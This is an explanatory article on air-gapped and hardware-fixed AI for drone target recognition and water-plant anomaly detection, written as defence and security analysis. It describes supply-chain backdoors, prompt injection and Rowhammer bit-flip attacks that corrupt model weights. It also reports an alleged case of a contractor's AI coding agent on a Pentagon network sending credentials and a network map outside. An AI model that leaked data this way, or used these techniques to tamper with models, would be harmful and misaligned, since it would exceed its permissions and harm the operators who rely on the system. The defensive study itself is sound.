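# Air-gapped and hardware-fixed AI for military identification and critical infrastructure

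## What do "air-gapped" and "immutable" mean for an AI system?

An air-gapped AI system is a machine-learning model that runs on equipment with no connection to outside networks. An immutable one, in the strict sense, runs from storage that the hardware prevents anyone from rewriting. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the operators of power, water and nuclear plants have reason to want both measures, because a leak or an unnoticed change could do great harm. Either measure can be used without the other. An air-gapped computer may store its model in an ordinary file that any administrator can overwrite, and a chip with permanently fixed contents may be part of a device with a radio link.

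Two invented but typical systems serve as examples here. One classifies vehicles in radar images of the ground taken from a drone. It assigns each object in an image to a class such as tank, lorry or bus, with a score for how well the object fits. This is automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data. The other system detects anomalies in a water plant. It compares readings of flow, pressure, chlorine level and pump state with the pattern of normal running, and raises an alarm when they depart from it. This detector belongs to operational technology, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

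### Weights, and what there is to protect

Both models are functions of the form y = f(x, w), where x is the input (an image, a set of readings), y is the output (a class, an alarm score), f is the program that does the arithmetic, and w is the weights, a large set of adjustable numbers that determine how inputs turn into outputs. In training, an algorithm runs the program over many examples and adjusts w a little at a time to reduce the error in y. In inference, when the finished model is used, the program computes y for new values of x without changing w.

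Security engineers separate three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that only authorised people can alter it, and availability means that it works when its users need it. For the radar classifier, confidentiality covers x and y, which show where the drone looked and what it found. It also covers w, since an enemy with a copy of the weights can test disguises against it in private. Secrecy matters less in the water plant, because someone who wants to hide a chemical overdose needs the detector to stay silent but doesn't need its data. Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that an adversary need not destroy an AI system, because degrading its performance, exhausting its resources or manipulating its outputs may be enough. These are failures of integrity and availability, and they can all occur without a breach of confidentiality.

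### Degrees of isolation

The usual definition of an air gap comes from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which is credited in the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015). NIST's *Glossary* draws on the CNSS version. Under this definition, an air gap is an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so that data cross "only manually, under human control". A technician can therefore carry a disk from one system to the other without breaching the air gap.

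"Air-gapped" describes an interface, so it is always short for "air-gapped from something". A network can be air-gapped from the internet with no gap between its own ten thousand users.

The definition also leaves out radio. In 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for web certificates, discussed adding "or wirelessly" to the first condition. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) worried that readers might then think a software setting could satisfy it. He expected that nobody could cross a real gap without physical tampering that leaves evidence, such as a cable where none should be. NIST's entry for *logical perimeter*, also taken from CNSS, uses "air gap" differently, as the common name for the point at which a responsible person reviews a system's output before it goes further. These two usages justify NIST's warning against taking its entries as official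 or preferred definitions.

In practice, people use "air-gapped" loosely for quite different arrangements, which can be ranked by how much can reach the model without anyone approving it.

The weakest is a filtered network, which connects to the internet and controls traffic with firewalls and access rules. NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, is connected to the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. A filtered network is not air-gapped, however strict its filters, because its connection is physical and automated.

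The next case is the accredited classified cloud, a data centre on a government network that carries secret work. Accreditation is the formal decision that a system is secure enough to operate on a given network. (CNSS marked the term for deletion in 2015 in favour of "authorization", but officials and suppliers still use it.) IBTimes UK describes SIPRNet, which handles classified information, and JWICS, which handles top-secret material, as air-gapped. They may be air-gapped from the internet, but agencies move data between networks of different classification through cross-domain solutions, which are approved systems that inspect data and pass them on. Where such a system works automatically, the network does not meet the strict definition at that interface. Nguyen's *Air-Gapped Security in a Connected World* describes classified clouds as part of a shift towards treating isolation as "a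 control objective rather than a fixed condition", which is a fair account of how the meaning of "air-gapped" has changed.

A one-way link is built around a data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. A water plant might use one to send readings to a monitoring office without letting any data back in. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) sets out five deployment regimes, from cloud-connected (C0) to air-gapped (C4), and places permanently installed diodes in C3 because no person has to carry out the transfer.

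The most isolated system is a fully disconnected device that runs inference locally, stores everything the model needs, and receives new material only through a controlled manual procedure. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* lists concerns that remain even for such a device: covert channels (unintended paths by which data leak out), insiders, and the difficulty of auditing what happened.

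The order of the middle two is debatable. A classified cloud that accepts only hand-carried data meets the definition better than a plant with a diode, but it ranks lower because so many people and machines share the isolated network. Product names don't show the degree of isolation. ExecutiveBiz reported in 2026 that BigBear.ai offers one generative AI platform both as a cloud service for classified work and as a local device, which the customer can connect or run fully air-gapped.

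### Three things people mean by a model that does not change

In the weakest sense of "immutable", the model does not learn in use, so its weights stay the same no matter how many queries it answers. This is normal for a model in inference and requires no special equipment, but it does not stop someone from replacing the file that holds the weights.

A file marked read-only is a little better protected. The mark is a software permission that prevents accidental changes and stops ordinary users from editing the file, but an administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights, can remove it.

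Hardware-enforced immutability means that the physical device, rather than just a software permission, prevents anyone from rewriting stored code or weights. Engineers can achieve or approximate this in several ways. Some rely on a root of trust, a component usually fixed in a chip, which must be correct for all later checks to be reliable. Some add attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which code and data it has loaded. Such a check detects a changed model but does not prevent the change.

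The output y also depends on the program f and on settings such as the score at which the water-plant detector raises its alarm, so fixing w alone does not fix y. An attacker who can raise that threshold can prevent alarms without changing the weights. For language models, the output can also depend on documents stored outside the model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how classified deployments use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up passages in a secure library, gives them to the model with the analyst's question, and often erases both when the session ends. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library without reports on China. This keeps secrets out of the weights, but changing the library can change the answers even when w is fixed.

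### One model in seven steps

The radar classifier exists for months or years before it reaches a drone, and the two protections begin late in that history.

| Step | What happens | Air gap | Fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data collection | Test flights supply radar images; people label the vehicles | Usually none | None |
| 2. Training | An algorithm adjusts the weights, often in a large data centre | Usually none | None |
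| 3. Release | Engineers test one version, approve it and add a digital signature | Usually none | None |
| 4. Transfer | Someone carries the file to the isolated side | Starts here | None |
| 5. Installation | Technicians load the weights into the device | Active | Starts once the weights are in place |
| 6. Operation | The drone flies and the model classifies | Active | Active |
| 7. Update | New weights replace the old | Slows the delivery | Blocks it, unless the design has an authorised route or someone swaps the part |

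An organisation can isolate the early steps too, and some military programmes may, but the controls on these steps are usually looser. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, observes that classified nuclear weapons systems remain on closed networks, while AI training pipelines and data staging areas often operate in less restricted spaces.

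This matters because a supply-chain compromise can enter in steps 1 to 3. Such a compromise is tampering with data, software, a model or hardware before its user receives it. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a classifier might report a bus when a vehicle has a particular pattern painted on its roof. If the tampering happens before release, the engineers unknowingly sign the altered weights. Their signature then proves that the file is the one they released, the technician carries it across the gap, and the hardware prevents any later change, including repair.

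A model that no one has tampered with has a milder version of the same problem. Drift is a change in real-world inputs that makes a trained model less accurate over time. When the enemy buys new vehicles or the water plant replaces its pumps, weights that were right at step 3 can be wrong by step 6, and immutability keeps them from being updated.

### The attackers

Neither measure is good or bad in general; each works against particular people.

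The air gap exists mainly to stop the remote intruder, who reaches the system over a network. Fixed hardware is a second line of defence. An intruder who gets in may read data or shut the device down but cannot leave altered weights behind.

Insiders already have permission to access a system. When a model runs on someone else's servers, they can include cloud providers, cluster administrators and even other tenants, all of whom *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) counts among those able to leak information about a hosted model or influence its results. Insiders can also break a system's isolation by accident. In late October 2026, IBTimes UK, relaying a WIRED investigation, reported that an Accenture contractor had allegedly linked a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent credentials and a map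 of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. The alleged leak would have needed a route to the internet, which NIPRNet has and an air-gapped network would not.

The supplier provides the data, software, model or chip before the air gap or immutability takes effect. An attacker at this stage may be the supplier or someone who has broken into its systems. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker quoted by IBTimes UK, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently after being moved to a classified one.

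An air gap doesn't protect a device that the enemy has captured, such as a crashed drone. *SecureInfer* (2025) notes that adversaries with local access to a language model on a device can use several stages of its operation to reconstruct it. Immutability can make capture more damaging, because the standard remedy is zeroisation, the deliberate erasure of secrets from a device that may fall into the wrong hands, and memory that can't be rewritten can't be wiped. Designers can get round this, for instance by storing the weights in encrypted form and erasing only the key, but they have to plan for it.

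Last, an enemy can control what the sensors detect. A decoy tank or a tampered chlorine probe changes x but not f or w, so the isolated, unaltered model correctly computes its answer from false evidence.

### From one isolated GPT-4 to the agreements of 2026

Language models came to classified networks later than image classifiers did, and they are now the most visible case of isolated AI. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that Microsoft had placed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft claimed this was the first major large language model to run fully separated from the internet. About 10,000 people could in theory access it, over a network open only to the US government. The service went live in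 early May 2024, but the intelligence community still had to test and accredit it.

William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, described the model as static, meaning that it could read files without learning from them. His reason was confidentiality, since a model that learned from its users' questions might later reveal them to somebody else. This is the weakest of the three senses of an unchanging model, and his description did not cover who could replace the weights.

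By 2026 what had been a single deployment was policy. Under the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced on 1 May, eight companies are to deploy their AI "for lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 handles data up to secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies already had contracts when the agreements were announced, while others were still settling details. The Pentagon gave no dates or sums. In July, Senator Warren's office criticised how little the department discloses about its use of such tools (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

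Anthropic, whose Claude model was already running on classified networks, is missing from the list because of a dispute over contract terms that is still in the courts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a Palantir system, had switched to ChatGPT and Grok months earlier.

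The 1 May announcement specifies classification levels but mentions neither physical isolation nor fixed weights. Fixed weights would conflict with the department's aim of avoiding dependence on one vendor. Michael's argument for having several vendors was that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week. The department keeps these models off the internet but intends to replace them.

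### The case for air-gapped language models

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, argued that sensitive users should go further and avoid cloud-based language models altogether. The Department of the Air Force's AI Accelerator sponsored the report. According to its abstract, cloud providers can see all their clients' queries, training data may be exposed, and hidden biases in a model could influence reports and decisions. The abstract also cites prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a language model will process, and the risk under data-protection law of handing intelligence and decision support to foreign companies. It gives the leak of Samsung's proprietary source code through ChatGPT as a real case, and recommends isolated systems for national defence, research laboratories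 and critical infrastructure.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The one about visibility is solid. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) independently supports it, stating that prompts and responses processed in the cloud are exposed to the provider and pointing to restrictions at JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs. An air gap removes that exposure completely. It only partly protects against prompt injection, because a poisoned document carried across the gap can still mislead the model, although there is no network over which the model could then leak data. An air gap does nothing about hidden bias, because the bias is in the weights, and an isolated copy of a commercial model has the same weights as the original.

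Isolation is one of several ways to protect data from a prying provider. *Confidential LLM Inference* measures the overhead of running models inside trusted execution environments, protected regions of a processor that shield data from the machine's operator, and presents them as the only practical protection for inference at present. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* proposes splitting the computation so that operations on client data run in a secure environment and the rest run in the cloud. Such protection may be enough for a bank, but some military users cannot choose it. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) starts from the rule that analysts in air-gapped intelligence settings may not send classified images or doctrine over external networks. It proposes a system that runs fully offline and traces each answer to its source.

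The main objection to full disconnection is model size. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these models need so much computing power that armed forces cannot run them locally and must use either a commercial cloud or a private one on the scale of Microsoft's. This is more accurate for the most capable models than for compact ones. *SecureInfer* reports that language models with around seven billion weights produce 5 to 20 tokens (word fragments) a second on small devices. For the most capable models, Microsoft in 2024 and the Pentagon in 2026 both responded to the size problem by bringing the cloud inside the classified network instead of putting the model on a disconnected machine. A vehicle classifier or an anomaly detector can be far smaller than any of these language models and run on the drone or in the plant's control room, so full disconnection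 and fixed hardware are practical for such systems.

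## How can hardware stop a model from being changed?

Suppose the radar classifier has 25 million weights of one byte each. The hardware then has to protect a 25-megabyte file, the program that uses it and a few settings. The mechanisms for doing this vary widely in strength. Someone can defeat the weakest by swapping a disc, while defeating the strongest would require manufacturing a new chip. Most of these mechanisms protect the weights in storage, but a processor normally works from a second copy in its working memory. Researchers have had the most success attacking that copy.

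### Discs, switches and fuses

Write-once storage is the simplest mechanism. In a recordable DVD, a laser makes permanent marks in a layer of dye, and no drive can remove them. The disc holds 4.7 gigabytes, enough for many copies of the classifier. But anyone who can open the drive can replace the disc with one that holds different weights. Some products sold as write-once are ordinary drives whose built-in software rejects a second write, so their protection still depends on software.

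A physical write-protect switch can block changes to memory that is otherwise rewritable. Many flash memory chips have a pin for this purpose. While a switch on the circuit board holds the pin at the right voltage, a suitably configured chip ignores every command to rewrite the protected region, whichever program sends it. A technician, or anyone else with physical access to the device, can turn the protection off, load new weights and turn it on again. If the technician forgets to turn it back on, the memory is left open to remote intruders. The key switch on Triconex safety controllers has the same weakness. Some switches don't block writing themselves. For example, the slider on an SD card only signals its position to the card reader, and the card accepts new data either way.

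A one-time-programmable fuse is a tiny link on a chip that a strong current permanently breaks. An intact fuse counts as 0 and a blown one as 1, so nobody can turn a 1 back into a 0. Because fuses are part of the processor, there is no disc to swap. But they are too bulky to hold a model. A processor typically has a few thousand fuses, and the classifier needs 200 million bits. Designers therefore use fuses for small but important items: the fingerprint of a cryptographic key, a version counter, or a lock that disables the port through which engineers read and write memory during testing.

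### Secure boot, step by step

Secure boot uses a few permanent bits to stop a device from running an altered file, whatever the file's size. It doesn't prevent anyone from rewriting the storage.

The hardware relies on two cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, usually 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

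Before delivery, the supplier computes the hash of the weights, h = H(w). It writes h into a short list called a manifest, adds a version number v, and signs the manifest. The device maker burns a hash of the supplier's public key into the fuses. Every time the device starts, it then goes through the same sequence:

1. The processor runs boot code from read-only memory that the chip factory formed. This code and the fuses are the root of trust.
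2. The boot code reads the public key from storage, hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. If they differ, the device stops.
3. With that key, the boot code checks the signature on the next program, the loader. The loader checks the signatures on the inference program and the manifest.
4. The loader compares the version number v with a counter c in the fuses, and stops if v is lower than c.
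5. The loader hashes the weights file and compares the result with h.
6. If everything matches, the loader copies the weights into working memory and starts the inference program.

In short, the device runs w only if the signatures are valid, H(w) = h, and v ≥ c.

The device needs the counter because signatures on old versions remain valid. If version 3 of the classifier mistakes a camouflaged launcher for a lorry and version 4 corrects this, an enemy who knows about the mistake would want to put version 3 back on the drone, and its signature would still pass. After a successful update the device therefore blows another fuse, which raises c and shuts out the older version. A counter made of 64 fuses can rise only 64 times. The counter also stops the operator from simply reinstalling version 3 if version 4 turns out to have a worse fault. The supplier has to sign the old weights again as version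 5.

What goes into the manifest matters as much as the cryptography. A careful designer also includes settings such as the water-plant detector's alarm threshold.

Secure boot depends on who can use the private key. Anyone who steals that key, or who can get the supplier to sign a file, can install whatever weights they like. The boot code can't be changed, so any mistake in it is permanent. The device also makes these checks only when it starts. A drone may start before every flight, but the detector in a water plant could easily run for a year between restarts.

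### What an attestation report proves

Secure boot controls what a device will run, but other parties need attestation to check what it is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic to hiding models and user data from the companies that host them, describes the usual arrangement. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module records hashes of the early boot process, the operating system and the programs that make up the workload. The hardware then signs these records with a protected key and sends them to whoever requested them.

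The records are hard to fake because software can only extend them, not set them to a chosen value. Before the device loads an item with the hash m, the chip replaces the current record r with H(r, m), the hash of the two together. The final value therefore depends on every item and the order in which they loaded. A malicious program anywhere in the sequence changes the value, and the program can't calculate a further item that would restore the original value. The person checking also sends a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

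A valid report shows that a chip with a particular key recorded particular hashes after its last start. Concluding that the right model is running requires further assumptions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the provider to guarantee that the root of trust measures correctly and that its private key has not leaked. An attacker with a leaked key could sign a valid report about a compromised device. Whoever checks the report must also know which hashes to expect. At an air-gapped site, staff must check reports themselves, using reference values and the chip maker's certificates that someone has physically brought in.

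Even a true report covers the weights only if the designer included them in the measurement, since the hash of an inference program does not cover the file that the program loads. It also cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the supplier signed them. The report describes only the moment of measurement, and the memory may have changed since.

Attestation can also control which devices are able to run a model. The owner encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a device whose attestation report matches the expected values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such policies for cloud services, where the decrypted weights then stay inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware prevents even the operating system from accessing that environment's memory and disables debugging tools that could alter the program as it runs. The environment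 is mainly meant to provide secrecy, but it also makes it much harder for malicious software to overwrite the weights while they are in use.

### The copy in working memory

Without that kind of isolation, the copy of the weights in use is exposed to tampering. The device copies the weights from storage into dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which is much faster, and the processor reads them from there for every radar image. DRAM must be writable to be useful, so an intruder who takes over the operating system after start-up can alter the weights with ordinary instructions. The file in storage is unchanged and still matches its hash. Restarting the device erases the alteration and much of the evidence of it.

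A program can also change data in DRAM without writing to it. Each bit is a small electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip from 1 to 0, or in some cells from 0 to 1. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. The attacking program can do this without permission to access the victim's data, as long as it has some data of its own in the neighbouring rows.

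In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make this work on a separate graphics card (GPU), the kind of processor that runs most neural networks. They tested three NVIDIA cards: a workstation A6000, a data-centre A100 and a laptop RTX 3080. They hammered four banks, or sections of memory, on each card for 30 hours per bank, with error correction switched off. Eight bits flipped on the A6000 and none on the other two cards. The most fragile cell flipped after a nearby row was opened about 12,300 times.

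Eight bits in 48 gigabytes doesn't sound like much, but a single one can be enough if it's the right one. The networks in the experiment stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign bit s, a five-bit exponent E and a ten-bit fraction F, so that

w = (−1)^s × 2^(E−15) × (1 + F/1024).

The top bit of the exponent is normally 0 for a weight smaller than 1. Changing it to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.03 becomes about 1,966 and dominates every sum that includes it.

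Lin and colleagues tried this on five well-known image classifiers. They made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and each time moved the model in memory so that the vulnerable cell held a different weight. In the worst of the 50 attempts on ResNet50, one flip cut accuracy on a standard set of photographs from 80.26% to 0.02%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would have scored 0.1%. Of the four flips they tested, the two that hit the top exponent bit were damaging, while the two that landed in the fraction had almost no effect. For one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough, on average, to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. They found no flip in a dangerous position for models with 32-bit weights.

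The attacker had to be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction off and a memory manager that immediately reassigns freed blocks. A drone that runs one classifier has no second user, so the attacking code would have to arrive inside the drone's own software. A classified cloud is more exposed, because thousands of authorised people may share its machines. The experiment also made the classifier get everything wrong, which a crew would probably notice, rather than making it miss one chosen tank. However, Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which bit flips planted backdoors, so flips can do more than reduce accuracy.

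Language models can fail less visibly. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two published attacks that search a model for its most sensitive bits. They flipped the bits in software, so their results measure the damage flips do, not how easily an attacker could cause them in real memory. In one attack, ten flips cut the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, from 71% to 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Such attacks tend to produce gibberish. The other attack, SilentStriker, is designed to keep the text fluent while making the answers wrong. With 160 flips, it cut the score from 70% to 37%. SilentStriker is surely worse for an intelligence analyst, because fluent text gives no sign that the answers are wrong.

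### Defending the working copy

The standard defence is error-correcting memory, which stores a few check bits with each block of data. On the A6000 these probably cover 16 bytes at a time and allow the card to correct one flipped bit or detect two. This should have been enough against GPUHammer, which caused only single-bit flips, but Lin and colleagues did not run the attack with error correction on. They measured only the slowdown in machine-learning tasks, which was 3% to 10%. NVIDIA recommended error correction, which also takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Error correction does nothing against an intruder who can write to memory normally, because the card computes new check bits to match the new data.

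About a year later, the same Toronto laboratory broke it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hammer the important rows much harder while still evading the memory's built-in protection. This raised the yield on the A6000 from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000. At that density, several flips sometimes land in the same block. On four cards of one generation, the team found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

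When error correction detects two flipped bits in a block, the card shuts down. With error correction on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, which could be enough to disable a system that depends on it. Three flips can cause the card to "correct" the wrong bit and continue with bad data. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to corrupt page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may access, and gained administrator control of the host computer. With double flips, this worked only when a common safeguard on the computer's main memory was off. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes. They didn't tamper with a model, but a program that can write anywhere in memory can also rewrite a model's weights.

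The attack failed on the newer cards they tried and on cards with other types of memory. But isolated systems often keep their hardware for many years, so an old vulnerable card could remain a risk for longer in a control room than in a commercial data centre. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes, memory that counts how often each row opens and refreshes its neighbours in time, and integrity checks on memory contents. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The earlier GPUHammer paper describes another option, using NVIDIA's partitioning and confidential-computing modes to keep different users' data out of the same memory bank, so that an attacker's data cannot sit next to the target's.

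*SANAI* puts the error correction into the model itself. It finds the layers where bit flips do the most harm and, in the version for language models, takes the four most significant bits of each eight-bit weight in those layers. For each group of 12 weights, or 48 bits, it calculates 88 check bits that can repair up to 12 errors. It hides the check bits in the least significant bits of weights in layers where flips do less harm, so the file doesn't grow. A secret key determines which weights share a group, so an attacker without it can't concentrate flips on one group.

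The code can repair up to 12 errors in a group of weights, exactly enough to correct the group if an attacker flips every sign bit. The most damaging flips are often to the sign bit, and each weight has only one. In tests by Rahaman and colleagues, the code restored a model damaged by SilentStriker to its original score of 70%, up from 37% after the attack.

The code can protect only part of a model because its check bits are stored in the remaining weights. Rahaman and colleagues put the limit at about 48% of the weights, beyond which the check bits spill into the protected layers. In one image classifier with 10% of its weights protected, the code repaired every protected group after an attack of 500 bit flips, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also damaged the unprotected weights. An attacker who has the key can overload groups again. The supplier also has to add the check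 bits before signing the model, since they change the weights and therefore the hash. A companion circuit that checks weights on their way to the processor added only 0.41% to the area of a small test accelerator. The circuit has been synthesised but not manufactured, and it raises an alarm but leaves the repair to software.

A simpler defence is for the device to hash the working copy again at intervals while the model runs and compare each result with the signed value h. At 500 megabytes a second, the radar classifier takes a twentieth of a second to hash, so frequent full checks are realistic. They are awkward for a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, which takes 32 seconds. A change made just after one check remains active until the next. The check also has to run somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as a separate security processor, because an intruder who controls the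 operating system can switch off an ordinary program.

Rahaman and colleagues object that such checks only raise an alarm. This objection is weaker for a device with protected storage, which can reload a clean copy within seconds, so fixed storage and repeated checks are more useful together than either is alone.

The most thorough defence is to keep no writable copy of the weights. If the processor reads them directly from read-only memory, an attacker has nothing in DRAM to alter. Small controllers often run programs straight from their storage chips. Reading weights this way is slow for larger models because the processor has to fetch them from storage for every input.

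Designers can reduce how far the weights have to travel by storing them in the circuits that do the arithmetic, but that alone doesn't stop them from being changed. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023), funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, covers chips for recognising radio transmitters, including for telling friend from foe. These chips hold each weight as the electrical conductance of a cell called a memristor. The cells keep their values without power and do the multiplication themselves. But they can be reprogrammed, and according to the survey they may offer attackers more openings than conventional circuits do.

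### Chips with the weights built in

A factory makes a chip layer by layer, printing each layer's pattern through a photomask, which works like a stencil. In mask read-only memory, the printed pattern determines every stored bit, so the contents are fixed during manufacture and no command can change them afterwards. Two recent projects apply this idea to entire language models, though for speed and energy savings rather than security, because a conventional processor uses much of its power fetching the same weights repeatedly.

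The HC1 is a working chip from the Canadian start-up Taalas, which lists it as a "technology demonstrator". It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors. Taalas measured its speed at more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* put that at almost ten times the speed of earlier solutions. Outsiders could see the speed in a public demonstration.

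Taalas had to compress the model to fit it onto the chip. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, quotes the company's description of a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. *Taalas HC1*, from the newsletter Kaitchup, whose writer has worked for Taalas as a contractor, says that this clearly lowers the model's quality. Anyone who tested the original Llama for a sensitive job would therefore have to repeat the tests on the chip. The model was also old when Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026, because Meta had released it in July 2024. AMD nevertheless agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, subject to regulatory approval, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

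The other project is much larger but exists only as a design. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed 16 chips to hold OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model with 120 billion weights. They laid out the circuits for a 5-nanometre process and simulated the system.

Their method shows what it means to put a weight into wiring. A neuron in the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

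w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

In this model n is 2,880, but each weight has four bits and so can take only 16 values. If w₁, w₃ and w₇ all equal 0.5, the circuit can add x₁, x₃ and x₇ first and multiply the total by 0.5 once. The design has one region for each of the 16 values, and a metal wire connects each input to the region for its weight. The place where the wire ends sets the weight, so someone would have to reroute the metal to change it.

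Liu and colleagues confine the weight wiring to a few upper layers, which also reduces the number of custom masks. Each chip takes about 70 masks, but 60 are shared by all 16 chips and only ten differ from chip to chip, so the full set needs 220 masks instead of 1,120. A new version of the model would need new copies of the 160 chip-specific masks, as part of a remake that they price at $44.3 million.

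The simulated system produces 249,960 tokens a second, but this total isn't comparable with the HC1's figure for a single user. The system can process up to 216 texts at once, which works out to roughly 1,160 tokens a second for each when every slot is full. Liu and colleagues also claim 5,555 times the throughput of an NVIDIA H100. This implies that the H100 produced only 45 tokens a second, which looks more like its speed for one user than for a fully loaded card, so the ratio probably overstates the new design's advantage.

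For security, the parts that remain writable matter more than the speed. In the design by Liu and colleagues, writable memory holds the working context (the record of the text so far) and the embedding tables, which convert each word fragment into the numbers that the rest of the model processes. Those tables are weights too, and someone who altered them could make the fixed circuits treat one word as another.

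The HC1's model can be changed in a different way. Taalas says that customers can set the length of the context window and fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that adjust the output of a layer. The fixed layer computes Wx and the adapter adds BAx, where W holds the fixed weights and A and B are much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, W has about 17 million weights, while an adapter of a typical size, rank 16, has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Companies use adapters because so few numbers can change how a model behaves, and an attacker could use them for the same reason. An owner who wants an unchanging model has to leave the adapters out or protect them like any other weights file, with a signature and repeated checks.

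Rowhammer can't alter weights built into a chip's wiring, because they aren't stored as electric charge. It can still corrupt the context, the adapters or the embedding tables if those are in DRAM. Built-in weights also have a drawback on a drone that the enemy may capture, because they can't be made unreadable by erasing an encryption key. A well-equipped laboratory could in principle strip the chip layer by layer and read the weights from the metal.

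The radar classifier and the water-plant detector are hundreds of times smaller than the HC1's model, so they are small enough to build into a chip. The table shows what each mechanism would do for them.

| Mechanism | Attacker stopped | Attacker not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once disc | A remote intruder who tries to rewrite the stored weights | Anyone who can swap the disc |
| Write-protect switch | A remote intruder, while the protection is on | Anyone who can reach the switch |
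| Fuses | Anyone who tries to restore an old key or lower the version counter | Someone who changes the weights, which are too large for fuses |
| Secure boot | An intruder or insider who replaces the stored weights or brings back an old version | Someone with the signing key, or an intruder who acts after start-up |
| Attestation | Someone who presents an altered device as the approved one | Someone with the chip's private key, a supplier who signed bad weights, or an intruder who acts after the measurement |
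| Error-correcting memory | Someone who can cause only isolated bit flips | Someone who can cause several flips in one block or write to memory directly |
| Repeated hash checks | Someone whose change has to last longer than the interval between checks | Someone who needs only a moment, or who controls the checking program |
| Weights in read-only memory or wiring | Anyone who can't replace the chip | Someone who swaps the chip, corrupts its design before manufacture, or alters adapters, settings or context |

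## What does an air gap block, and what still crosses it?

Fixed hardware stops people from changing a model, but not from copying its weights or watching what it does over a network connection. An air gap removes that connection, so it blocks any attack that needs a network, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### What disconnection stops

Most obviously, an air gap blocks remote login from outside the network. Administrators of connected machines usually log in remotely, and a thief with a stolen password can do the same from another continent. On an isolated machine, the password works only from inside the network, so the thief also needs a way into the building.

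An air gap also prevents theft of weights over a network. Without one, an attacker with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could copy the 25-megabyte radar classifier in two seconds and a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights in about 21 minutes.

An air gap also blocks silent updates, so the model changes only when someone brings in a new one. On connected systems, many suppliers replace their software without asking, so whoever controls the supplier's update server controls the program and perhaps the model.

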